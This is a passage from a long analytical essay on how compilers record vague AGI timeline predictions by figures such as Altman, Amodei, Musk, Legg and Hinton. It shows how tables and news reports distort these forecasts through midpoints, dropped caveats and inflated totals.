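Wark's respondents were government officials in the 1960s, and he suspected that those who disliked putting numbers on words hadn't bothered to reply. People misread probability phrases in other fields too. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, publishes an official percentage range for each of its phrases, but when the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested them on people in 24 countries, readers put them closer to 50% than the official definitions do. Their readings were more accurate when the percentages appeared next to the words.

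Suppose Altman meant 3,000 days, and that the chance of superintelligence is the same every year. If "possible" meant a 10% chance by December 2032, his median date is in 2078. If it meant 80%, his median is in 2028. That fifty-year difference is much larger than the eight years between a deadline of 2,000 days and one of 5,000.

The top of that range is unlikely, because someone with a median of 2028 probably wouldn't put an exclamation mark after a later date and add that it may take longer. But nothing in the essay helps us decide between 15% and 50%.

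### Scoring a "possible"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began running forecasting tournaments in the 1980s, argues that nobody can score forecasts worded this way. If superintelligence exists by the end of 2032, Altman can claim that he predicted it, and if it doesn't, he can say that he only called it possible. Tetlock worries more that people whose forecasts can't be proved wrong don't find out how good their judgement is, and neither does anyone who relies on them.

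The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, requires a probability. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) defines it as the average squared difference between the probability a person stated and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a compiler reads Altman's "possible" as a 10% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2032, he scores 0.81 if it arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. If the compiler reads it as 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. Altman's score therefore depends on a probability that the compiler chose and he never stated.

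Tetlock's remedy is to make forecasters state a probability and a deadline. This works in a tournament, but it doesn't help with statements people have already published.

### Five to 500 years

A range of years may contain no more information than the word "possible", though it looks more precise. In 1977 John McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years". Armstrong's midpoint rule for the MIRI collection turns this into 2229, halfway between 1982 and 2477, though McCarthy almost certainly did not have that year in mind. If he had instead used the other version of his quip in 1977, "four to four hundred years", the rule would give 2179, which is 50 years earlier.

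The midpoint of such a wide range depends almost entirely on its upper end. If McCarthy had said "fifty to 500 years", the lower end would be ten times as far away, but the midpoint would move by only 23 years, to 2252. Because the upper end of his range is a hundred times the lower, it makes more sense to find the middle by multiplying. Fifty is ten times five, and 500 is ten times fifty, so the middle is fifty years, or 2027. I. J. Good reasoned this way when he multiplied or divided his twenty years by 1½.

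McCarthy didn't predict 2027 either, though that year looks quite plausible today. The most natural reading of "five to 500 years" is that nobody could know how long it would take, and every method that converts the statement to a single year loses that uncertainty.

### Choices for a compiler

Here is what the common methods do with the two sentences. For Altman's, the range uses Morris's 2,000 to 5,000 days.

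| Method | Altman, 2024 | McCarthy, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude statements without a date | No entry | No entry, unless a range counts as a date |
| Record a range | 2030–2038 | 1982–2477 |
| Record the midpoint of the range | 2034 | 2229 |
| Record only limits | No minPY, no maxIY | maxIY 1982, minPY 2477 |

Excluding undated statements is the easiest option to defend. Inhumain requires a prediction to have an "explicit or strongly implied deadline" and doesn't count vague aspirations. But people who think AGI is far away, or that nobody can know when it will arrive, are less likely to give a date, so the rule removes more of them than of the optimists. *Timelines to Transformative AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about AI with very large effects on society, ran into this problem. It started from a list of well-known people, many of whom turned out to have made no prediction. A reader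 commented that sceptics are less in the habit of giving numbers.

The web page *AGI Predicted Dates* has two tables that its owner got from a chatbot. In the first, the expected year is "Decades away" for the AI scientist Yann LeCun and "Uncertain" for the researcher Andrew Ng. The second table, which came from a longer search, has thirteen rows, each with a predicted year or decade, and doesn't include LeCun or Ng. We don't know why the chatbot dropped them, but anyone who counts only the second table will find no sceptics like them.

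There is also some evidence that people who hedge are better forecasters. Zong and colleagues analysed 55,099 written forecasts by 2,284 members of Good Judgment Open, a forum where people predict political events. The 500 most accurate members wrote a larger share of uncertain statements than the 500 least accurate. Phrases like "it seems unlikely" were associated with accurate forecasters, and "it will be" with inaccurate ones. However, everyone also had to give a percentage, and the hedges were in the accompanying explanations, so the study doesn't show that a forecast is better without a number. It does suggest that a compiler who excludes cautious speakers may exclude some of the best forecasters.

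Recording a range keeps these people in the collection, but it can confuse a forecaster's uncertainty about the date with a coder's uncertainty about what the forecaster meant. Inhumain lists Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 prediction as 2028 to 2043 because Hinton said 5 to 20 years. Morris supplied the range of 2030 to 2038 for Altman, and its width depends only on how many thousands "a few" can mean. If that range appeared in the same table, readers would think Altman was surer of his date than Hinton was. A range also leaves out the forecaster's caveats. Hinton wrote "5 to 20 years but without much confidence", but AIMultiple's 2026 edition includes those words only in its reference list, not in its main text.

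Recording only limits, as AI Impacts did, gives McCarthy two dates that are faithful to his words but useless in practice. Altman's sentence gives no dates, because he doesn't say whether superintelligence is more likely than not by the 2030s, and he attaches no year to his confidence that it will come. Strict coding would therefore exclude him. Inhumain's compilers were less strict with LeCun, whose "decades away" they entered as "~2043+". They evidently took "decades" to mean two, although he may have meant five. If the plus sign is lost when the entry is copied, LeCun will appear to predict AGI for 2043.

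Another option is to have several people code the same statements without seeing each other's answers or the speakers' names, and to publish how often they agree. The raw percentage overstates their reliability, because coders also agree by chance. Suppose two people sort 100 statements by whether the speaker thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2040. Each says yes to 70 of them, and they agree on 80. If each had chosen 70 statements at random, they would still have agreed on about 58, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. They therefore agreed on 22 more statements than expected by chance, out of a possible 42, or 52%. Statisticians call this figure Cohen's kappa, and 52% would suggest that the rules or the statements are unclear.

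Independent coding takes time, and it measures only whether coders interpret a statement the same way. Three coders who assume that "a few" means three will all arrive at 2032, even though Altman may have meant something else. But independent coding would at least have revealed the ambiguity of his sentence, since different readers have dated his prediction to 2032, 2035 and 2038.

A coder could instead ask the speaker, as the planning staff asked Kent. But famous people may not reply, and any reply is a new statement from a later date. In September 2025, a year after the essay, Altman told the newspaper Die Welt that "in another couple of years" it would be very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people cannot make on their own, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). That points to about the autumn of 2027, only 1,100 days after the essay.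 He may have meant this all along, or he may have since become more optimistic or loosened his definition of superintelligence. Speakers may also misremember what they meant, as Minsky's later accounts of his own views suggest.

### Speakers who don't know

Kent wanted analysts to use numbers wherever they could, but he also defended the bare "possible". In many of the most important cases, he wrote, an analyst can say only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and should then call it possible and stop. Readers will know to prepare for it, as long as the analyst doesn't use the word for everything. By this standard, McCarthy's range may be an accurate report of what he knew. Hinton, after giving his range of 5 to 20 years, added that "nobody really knows".

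Arguably, people are rarely so ignorant. Someone who says she has no idea when AGI will arrive may still prefer to bet on one side of 2050, and we can learn something about her probability from that preference. But the numbers we get this way can depend heavily on the question, as the 17-year gap in the survey by Grace and colleagues showed, so some of their precision must come from the questionnaire.

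Vagueness can also be deliberate. Kent complained that analysts look for expressions that convey a definite meaning but free them from responsibility for it. Altman's sentence would serve that purpose well, because it leaves most readers thinking that superintelligence is close without promising anything. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise more than $6 billion at the time. But an honest person who was sure about the direction of progress and unsure about its speed might have written the same words. A compiler can't tell from the sentence whether the vagueness was evasive or honest, so it is safer to print the sentence next to whatever code it gets.

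Kent's office had a similar problem with its tables. Its customers didn't accept "impossible to estimate" as an answer and would ask what the analysts were paid for. Once, the office had to produce figures on how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The analysts put warnings in the text but worried that someone would separate the tables from it. So they printed in red across the tables that nobody should use them without the full warning.

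## Tables of what AI company leaders predict, 2023 to 2026

Most AGI predictions now reach readers in tables. A typical table lists names and years, sometimes with a few words about where each year came from. Many of the people listed run AI companies. Prize-winning scientists, authors and perhaps one well-known critic appear in the same column, as though all their predictions were the same kind of evidence.

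The review by 80,000 Hours keeps these people apart. It divides forecasters into five groups and judges each group separately.

| Group | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | See the next systems first; most right about recent progress | Optimists choose the job; gain from hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers | Understand the technology; less selected for optimism | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already wrong |
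| Metaculus forecasters | Good at near-term questions; interested in AI | Perhaps selected for that interest; near-term skill may not carry over |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Good at near-term questions | Know less about AI; some forecasts already wrong; answered before the AI boom of 2023 |
| Samotsvety (2023) | Excellent record; know more about AI | Near-term skill may not carry over; selected for thinking AI important |

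The fourth row rests on only 33 people. Samotsvety is a team of especially successful forecasters who have spent much more time on AI.

The review doesn't favor forecasters just because they have less commercial interest in AI. In 2022, published researchers thought AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python programs until about 2027, but it arguably could in 2023. Company leaders erred in the other direction, and 80,000 Hours guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, "but maybe only by a few years".

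The review's figure for the leaders is the least well supported of the five, though. The summary table gives their forecast, as of January 2025, as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, and lists their definition as unclear. According to the text, they expect AGI in two to five years, which from January 2025 means 2027 to 2030. These could both be true if the leaders meant a 50% chance by about 2028, but leaders rarely give percentages, and the review doesn't explain how it derived one. Parts of the summary table are also out of date. The text gives the February 2026 Metaculus forecast, a 25% chance by 2029, while the table still has 2027.

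In May 2025, Dilmegani listed twelve "of the most prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers" for AIMultiple. If we use the midpoint of each range, the median prediction is 2033 or 2034. Six of the twelve run or finance large AI or chip companies: Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and the investor Masayoshi Son. The median for these six is 2028, compared with about 2038 for the other six. A compiler could therefore move the typical date by years by adding or dropping executives.

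The other six include Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, who is listed with the year 2040. Winston died in 2019, but Dilmegani still listed him in the November 2026 edition. LeCun, who thinks scaling up language models won't lead to human-level AI, is discussed further down the page but isn't on the list.

### Amodei's "as early as 2026"

Most entries for Amodei go back to his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. By May 2025, Dilmegani's list had reworded this as "expects singularity by 2026". This wording turns the earliest date he gave into the latest date he expects, and it omits his definition of powerful AI.

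Journalists then worked from the list. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* includes Amodei among those who believe AGI "may even happen as soon as 2026", which restores some of the doubt. *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025), a Popular Mechanics article reposted by other sites, reports that the head of Anthropic expects it in "about 6 more months or so". The six months probably come from reading "by 2026" as "before 2026 begins" and counting from the middle of 2025. Amodei had made no such prediction, and the headline attributes the date to scientists in general.

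*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists Amodei's prediction as 2026–2027 and calls it a "conservative timeline", although no other prediction in its table starts earlier.

Readers have also made his prediction sound later than it was. On 3 December 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* said that his 2024 essay "suggests we weren't anywhere near" AGI. Keumars Afifi-Sabet wrote both this article and the one in Live Science, and apparently used the same essay first as an example of a very early prediction and then as an example of scepticism. Amodei had written both "as early as 2026" and "much longer" in the same sentence, so quoting only half of it can support either reading.

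His later statements have been recorded no more accurately. According to Dilmegani's February 2026 edition, Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AGI would likely occur "within a few years (2027)". A few years from January 2026 would normally be later than 2027. The year matches the "1–2 years" in Amodei's January essay, but the entry omits his caveat that it could take much longer.

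In September 2026, Amodei turned from when powerful AI might come to how fast companies should build it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must slow down the improvement of their models. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted his hope that this would provide "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". The year or two is the time a slowdown would add, and the sentence gives no date for reaching critical levels. A compiler could easily misread it as a forecast and enter "1–2 years" next to his name.

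As of December 2026, the year given in most of these tables is almost over. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, a compiler who recorded Amodei's prediction as "by 2026" will have to mark it wrong. But his actual 2024 statement can't turn out wrong, because he only said how early powerful AI could come.

### Musk's two events

In Dilmegani's list of November 2026, Musk expects an AI "smarter than the smartest of humans by 2026", without a date for the statement. The source is an April 2024 Reuters report with "next year" in the headline, meaning 2025. In the interview behind the report, Musk said this would probably happen next year or within two years, and 2026 is the later date. All three editions of the list repeat the entry word for word. By the third, only seven weeks of 2026 were left, and a reader could mistake the entry for Musk's current forecast.

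El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list 2029 for Musk instead, with the note "Consistent predictions". They cite "X posts (2025)" but no particular post. Musk had named 2029 on the platform well before 2025. In May 2022, he wrote that he would be surprised if AGI didn't exist by 2029. In March 2024, he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029.

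The March 2024 post shows how both tables could reflect the same opinion. The compiler who listed 2026 recorded when Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest person, and the one who listed 2029 may have recorded when he expected it to be smarter than all people combined. A reader who compares the two dates will think that he changed his mind or contradicted himself. Between 2022 and 2024 he did move his date for something like AGI several years earlier, but neither table shows this.

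### Do early dates serve the companies?

People who distrust these predictions usually point out that AI companies benefit from them. Investors will pay more for a share in a company that might build AGI in two years than in one that might build it in thirty. Engineers may also prefer to join the company that seems closest to AGI. 80,000 Hours writes that the leaders want "to hype their own work and raise funding", and Dilmegani says that entrepreneurs gain from increased interest in AI.

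A reader made a more specific complaint in the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Amodei had said on a podcast in August 2023 that something like AGI could be two or three years away. Twenty months later, the reader noted, he still seemed to think it was two or three years away. The reader compared this with Musk, who had said almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were at most a year away, and suspected that technology executives keep saying a breakthrough is the same number of years away.

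Repeating a forecast counts much less against Amodei than against Musk. An honest estimate can stay constant, as with the forecaster who keeps expecting AGI in twenty years. If she instead kept giving even odds of AGI within two and a half years, her forecast would imply a 63% chance of no AGI in the first twenty months, so a sincere forecaster would often end up repeating an estimate as Amodei did. If each of Musk's forecasts about cars meant even odds within a year, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand, so he was either far too optimistic for a decade or not really forecasting.

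On the podcast, Amodei spoke of a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. His later definition of powerful AI, which compares it to Nobel Prize winners, sets a higher standard, and this may also explain part of the apparent delay. The predicted wait got shorter after the reader's complaint. Two to three years from April 2025 ends in 2027 or 2028, and so does "1–2 years" from January 2026.

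The money at stake has grown since then. Anthropic went public in mid-November 2026, in a listing that Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026) called a record. Investors also react quickly to what Amodei writes. On 30 November, he mentioned in an essay that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

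But a leader's financial interest doesn't always favour an early date. Dilmegani argues that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, benefits from setting a high bar for AGI, because its arrival would end his company's exclusive partnership with OpenAI. Nadella has said that 10% economic growth in the developed world would be a sign of AGI. Growth that fast would probably come long after the first capable system. Yet Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would match people at most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months.

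### Three replies

The first reply to the argument about incentives is that company leaders know more than the public. They see systems months earlier and know what their researchers plan to build next. This knowledge would justify somewhat earlier dates even from a leader with nothing to sell. It would be most useful for predicting the next year or two, since leaders haven't seen the systems that will exist in 2035 either.

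Others reply that the leaders believed in AI first and started companies because of that belief. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he had become convinced AI would "eventually" be the best way to speed up medical research. By 2016, he was working on the risks of AI, years before Anthropic existed. This account suggests that his belief in powerful AI is older than his stake in it, but he wrote it in 2026, and "eventually" isn't an early date. Even if the reply is right, it doesn't make the dates more accurate. AI Impacts' argument about optimists entering the field applies even more strongly to people who found companies. Their dates could be sincere and still much too early.

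The newest reply is that someone who wanted to hype AI wouldn't ask everyone to slow down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November, after the September essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest part of training, from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic will delay further if its security and safety work isn't good enough by then. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to that work and is moving more than a hundred others.

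Amodei also asked for laws requiring companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day wait. Someone who privately thought AGI was thirty years away would have little reason to want such a rule. Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Altman has told his staff OpenAI is also open to slowing down its most advanced work.

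Sceptics can answer that calling your own product too powerful to build quickly is also advertising. Amodei himself mentions that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture (shaping regulation to suit the company). A six-week delay is small compared with timelines measured in years. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This makes the essays weaker evidence of what Amodei expects, though it doesn't prove that the calls for a slowdown are insincere, since a company that fears its rivals may speed up while asking for rules that would slow everyone.

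### Evidence that could separate the explanations

If leaders name early dates to raise money, the dates they predict should get earlier before a funding round and later after it closes. Checking this would take many statements by the same person, each with the exact day it was made. Most tables of names and years leave out the day, so they can't be used to answer the question readers most often ask about them.

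Leaders' private statements would be better evidence. If an executive tells investors that AGI is two years away but plans internally for a 2035 without it, the public date is probably marketing. Altman's remarks to his staff are closer to private statements, but he may have expected reporters to hear about them.

A share prospectus is also useful, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. According to Tahiti Infos, Anthropic says in its prospectus that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Both claims are about the present and neither gives a date for AGI, but they suggest that the company was willing to put its belief in fast progress into a legal document.

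People who leave the industry give up some of the incentive. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the AI industry in September 2026, saying that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Exame tells his story alongside Amodei's). His departure is evidence that at least some insiders mean what they say, but it can't show whether their beliefs came from what they saw at work or from optimism about AI's abilities that they already had when they arrived. People who leave quietly because they now think AGI is far away are also less likely to be in the news.

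Inside knowledge and long-standing optimism should produce different mistakes. If leaders' advantage comes mainly from seeing unreleased systems, they should do clearly better than outsiders on questions about the next six to twelve months, but little better beyond that. Optimists without special knowledge should predict events too early however far ahead they look. In the review by 80,000 Hours, leaders were more accurate than others about recent progress but still too optimistic, which fits a mixture of both. The forecasting panel that Murphy and colleagues describe is weak evidence against inside knowledge, since the technical staff of AI companies gave forecasts much like everyone else's.

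These explanations can all be true of the same person. Somebody may found a company because she expects AGI soon, see encouraging results there, and also give investors her most exciting prediction. Compilers don't need to decide between the explanations. They can put company leaders in a separate category and record the date and audience of each statement.

### How AIMultiple reached 10,000 predictions

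A large collection can also benefit the executives whose predictions it includes. Dilmegani's February 2026 edition has "9,800 Predictions Analyzed" in its title, up from 8,590 in May 2025, and the November edition advertises 10,000. The stated contents of the three editions are as follows.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 5,288 | over 4,900 | over 6,000 |
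| Forecasts from platforms and Samotsvety | 3,290 | about 4,400 | 3,900 |
| Named individuals | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Sum | 8,590 | about 9,300 | about 9,900 |
| Number in the title | 8,590 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The named people, whom readers notice first, make up about 0.1% of the total in May 2025 and 0.2% in the later editions. The February and November editions each list 14 of them, although the stated count is 15 in February and 18 in November.

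The reported number of survey respondents is too high. Dilmegani reports that 550 participants answered the older survey by Müller and Bostrom. The results page on the site of PT-AI, a conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI, shows 170 replies from 549 people invited. AIMultiple apparently counted everyone invited, which adds 380 people who never answered.

In May 2025, Dilmegani also included a survey of 475 people by the AI association AAAI among the surveys in which experts "estimated when AGI/singularity might occur". As the page itself says a few lines later, the AAAI survey didn't ask for a date. (The same page gives the number of surveys as five, ten and fifteen in different places, and describes nine.)

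By February 2026, the AAAI survey had moved to another part of the page, and the eight remaining surveys add up to 4,932 people, which explains "over 4,900". The title's 9,800 is still about 450 higher than the sum of its parts. Adding back the 475 people from AAAI would close the gap almost exactly, so perhaps the total still includes them.

The main new source behind the November rise to "more than 6,000 AI researchers and experts" is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Dilmegani lists 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public in its latest round. With all 858 included, the surveys of AGI dates on the page total 5,790 people, and they pass 6,000 only if the AAAI respondents count as well. If this is how AIMultiple got its figure, about one in ten of its "AI researchers and experts" are ordinary members of the public and several hundred others didn't predict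 a date, so the additions don't make the figure more informative about what researchers think.

Dilmegani's first total may count some people more than once, because its 3,290 Metaculus predictions come from four questions, with 1,563, 1,474, 172 and 81 participants. Anyone can answer all four, and people interested in one AGI question are likely to answer another, so the true number of people could be as low as 1,563. The questions also concern different events, including "weakly general" AI and a machine that passes a long Turing test.

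The large number in the title, whether 9,800 or 10,000, has little bearing on the analysis and does not affect the graph. Dilmegani plots yearly weighted averages separately for surveys, platforms and individuals, and the data that AIMultiple offers for download come to 274 points. But a list of executives impresses readers more if it seems to belong to an analysis of thousands of scientists.

### From "predictions" to "expert predictions"

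Nearly four in ten of the 8,600 predictions on Dilmegani's AIMultiple page came from Metaculus, where anyone can sign up. The full set is not described in the page's title as coming from experts, and the first line mentions the "community". Others did not keep this distinction. The Lifeboat Foundation, which collects news about future technology, introduced the page as an analysis of "nearly 8,600 expert predictions". Live Science wrote of "thousands of expert opinions" and attributed the predictions to scientists, AI experts and entrepreneurs.

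*Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* calls the collection a "survey" with "respondents", as if 8,590 people had answered the same question. *AGI Predicted Dates*, a page with tables from a chatbot, lists "AI Multiple (Survey of 8,590 predictions)" as a single row among individual people, with the date 2040–2050. Averaging that column gives thousands of people the same weight as one executive, and counts some executives twice because they are also among the 8,590.

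Errors spread along with the total. AIMultiple's first two editions gave 2040 as the even-odds date from the survey by Grace and colleagues, but the correct date is 2047. Live Science turned the 2040 date into AGI "by 2040 at the latest", presenting an even-odds date that was already seven years too early as a certainty. The article's subheading says scientists generally expect AGI before 2040, although its text says most surveys put even odds between 2040 and 2061.

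By November 2026, AIMultiple had corrected the survey's date and a sentence in the February edition that placed Amodei at OpenAI instead of Anthropic. Copies on other sites keep the old version. The November edition has a new mistake, which other sites will probably copy too. Dilmegani writes of the panel's forecast for 2050 that "50% of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists", but the forecast was a 50% chance that most of them will agree.

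### Rows without a source in a research paper

Researchers may cite a table in a paper for years after a news article would have gone out of date. A table by El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, of two universities in Tunis, lists seven predictions "by Leading AI Experts", four of whom run AI companies. It gives 2030–2035 for Hassabis, with the source "Public statements (2025)". For Amodei and LeCun, the source is "Interviews (2025)".

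None of these can be looked up. The paper's long reference list contains no statement by Amodei, Hassabis or Musk. Its only entry by LeCun is a 2023 newspaper interview about whether to slow down AI research, so it can't be one of the 2025 interviews. Only the rows for Altman and for *AI 2027* lead to a document.

Altman's entry is 2027–2029, sourced to a 2024 blog post, and the post in the reference list says "a few thousand days". Even two thousand days from its publication would end in March 2030, after the whole range in the table. The row for *AI 2027* gives the forecasters' most likely year, not their medians. If the two rows with sources are this imprecise, we have little reason to trust the other five.

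Hassabis's row, 2030–2035, may still be a fair summary of something he said. *AGI Predicted Dates* has the same years and explains them as "within 5 to 10 years as of 2025". But that table is also unsourced, and AIMultiple lists what may be the same statement as "by 2035". None of the three shows whether Hassabis meant even odds, a likely range or something he thought possible.

It is also unclear how the paper's table was compiled. Two links in the reference list, including the one to LeCun's interview, end in a tag that ChatGPT adds to the links it provides, so an author, or someone whose links the paper copied, found at least two sources with a chatbot. This doesn't show that a chatbot produced the table, but a source description like "Public statements (2025)" is easy to write without consulting a particular statement.

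The paper also cites AIMultiple, listing a page by Dilmegani and a co-author among "several other surveys". Its reference list gives the page's title as *AGI timelines: Surveying AI researchers in 2025*. AIMultiple's collection summarizes other people's surveys, including the one by Grace and colleagues that the paper cites two sentences earlier. A reader of the paper will think that a second group of researchers was surveyed and gave similar answers.

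Later authors can cite El Louadi and Ben Romdhane for what Hassabis or Musk predicted. Because the citation has names, a year and a title, it will look better than a link to a website, but readers who follow it will find the source given as "Public statements (2025)".

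## The same speakers quoted years apart

When the people in a collection change from decade to decade, it's hard to tell whether opinions have changed. AI Impacts, for example, compared public predictions from before and after 2000, but the early and late speakers are mostly different people. Comparing one person's statements over the years avoids this problem.

A forecaster's date can change for several reasons. She may have seen new evidence about AI, or she may now use the same word for an easier or harder event. One interviewer may have asked how early AGI could arrive, and a later one when it probably would. She may also be speaking to a different audience, with different reasons to sound excited or careful. Only a change based on new evidence shows that she has learned something about when AGI will arrive. The other changes can also hide a change of mind, because she may give the same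 year for a different event or in answer to a different question.

### Shane Legg and 2028

Legg (2009), who later co-founded DeepMind, used a blog post of 7 December, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, to review a prediction he had held for ten years, that "roughly human level AGI" would arrive in 2025. He had now written down his probabilities. The most likely year was still about 2025, but the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He explained that he hadn't become more pessimistic. The date moved from 2025 to 2028 because he was now giving an average, which was pulled up by the chance he gave to the 2030s.

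Legg expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 operations per second by about 2020, so he no longer thought hardware would be the obstacle. Neuroscientists were finding that the brain uses a form of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) that AI researchers already knew. The cortex was the hard part, and he guessed that machine-learning researchers would have something to fill its role within ten years. In the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident when other well-informed people, such as Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, disagreed. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, and admitted that this was "quite likely a selection bias".

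Other people picked different years out of this forecast. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, put "2025!" in the headline and "2025 to 2028" in the text. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reports that five weeks before that post, Legg ended a talk with a slide called "A vision of the early 2020's". Legg was drawing conclusions from assumptions about that period, so the slide was a scenario and not necessarily a forecast. A compiler who recorded both dates would think that Legg had moved his prediction several years later between Halloween and early December.

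In 2011 Alexander Kruel, whose interviews make up about a third of the edited MIRI collection, asked Legg for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Legg said 2018, 2028 and 2050. At the end of that year he wrote that his prediction was unchanged, and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak in 2025 and its average in 2028. If such a curve starts at the end of 2011, it reaches 50% in about 2027 and 90% in about 2036. His two statements of 2011 therefore differ by about one year in the 50% date but by about fourteen in the 90% date. This is probably because Kruel asked for three separate percentages, while Legg's own version was a single curve.

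The Boys Who Cried AI catalogue lists 2018 as Legg's predicted date for AGI and marks the prediction wrong, but Legg had given AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by then. The quotation on his page doesn't appear in the interview the catalogue links to as its source.

Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2023 that the chance of AGI by 2028 was still 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). In December 2025, he gave Hannah Fry the same odds and year on Google DeepMind's podcast, but for "minimal AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains that he means an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years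 later.

Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, a page in an archive of quotations, attributes to him a 2009 forecast of even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. His 2009 post doesn't give even odds or use the term "minimal AGI", and it doesn't define "roughly human level". Legg told Kruel in 2011 that "human level" was a rather vague term. His date has hardly moved if he meant something like minimal AGI all along, but it has moved from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034 if he meant something closer to full AGI.

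A forecaster who repeats the same date years later, under the same definition, may still have responded to news. Legg's 2009 curve gives about a 44% chance of AGI by the end of 2025. Someone who believed it, and learned only that AGI hadn't arrived by then, should have moved her median from about 2027 to about the end of 2030. To keep saying 2028, Legg needed either news about AI that brought his median forward by about two years or an easier definition. A different audience explains little here, since he held much the same date before DeepMind existed and gave it to blog readers, an independent podcaster and his own company's podcast.

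### Ray Kurzweil and the Turing test

Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and he later bet on this against Kapor. In the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, the poster recalls that in 2014 Kurzweil gave the same year for a different event, "human-level artificial general intelligence". The predicted wait was 30 years in 1999 and 15 in 2014, and as of December 2026 it is about three.

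In 1999 it was reasonable to expect a machine to pass for human in conversation only when it could do everything a person can. No program could keep up an open conversation, and a judge in a Turing test can ask about anything, so a machine that passed would seemingly need most of what people know. Simon's colleagues had reasoned about chess in much the same way. Language models weakened this connection because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so sounding like a person is one of the things they do best. A machine could now pass for human well before it can do everything a person can.

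The difficulty of the Turing test also depends on who runs it. A five-minute test with a casual judge is much easier to pass than hours of questions from an expert who knows how these models fail. One compiler could mark Kurzweil's prediction as fulfilled years early after a short test, while another who recorded it as a prediction of AGI could keep it open until 2029. Kurzweil can repeat his 1999 prediction word for word, but it now commits him to less than it seemed to then. He named a year without a probability distribution, so we can't calculate how much favorable evidence he needed to keep that date.

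### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

Hinton's predicted date has moved by decades. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports that he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society conference that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070." This is a reverse prediction, which gives an earliest date but no latest one.

Hinton's estimates from the spring of 2023 are in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, an online post that often includes the questions he was asked, and in Musto (2023), a Fox News report on an NPR interview. His April 2025 estimate comes from PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* (2025).

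| When | What was to arrive | Hinton's estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI | "No sooner than 2070" | 2070 or later |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | "20 years or less" | By 2043 |
| 3 May 2023 | AI smarter than a human | "5 to 20 years" | 2028–2043 |
| Late May 2023 | AGI | "Maybe only five years away" | 2028 |
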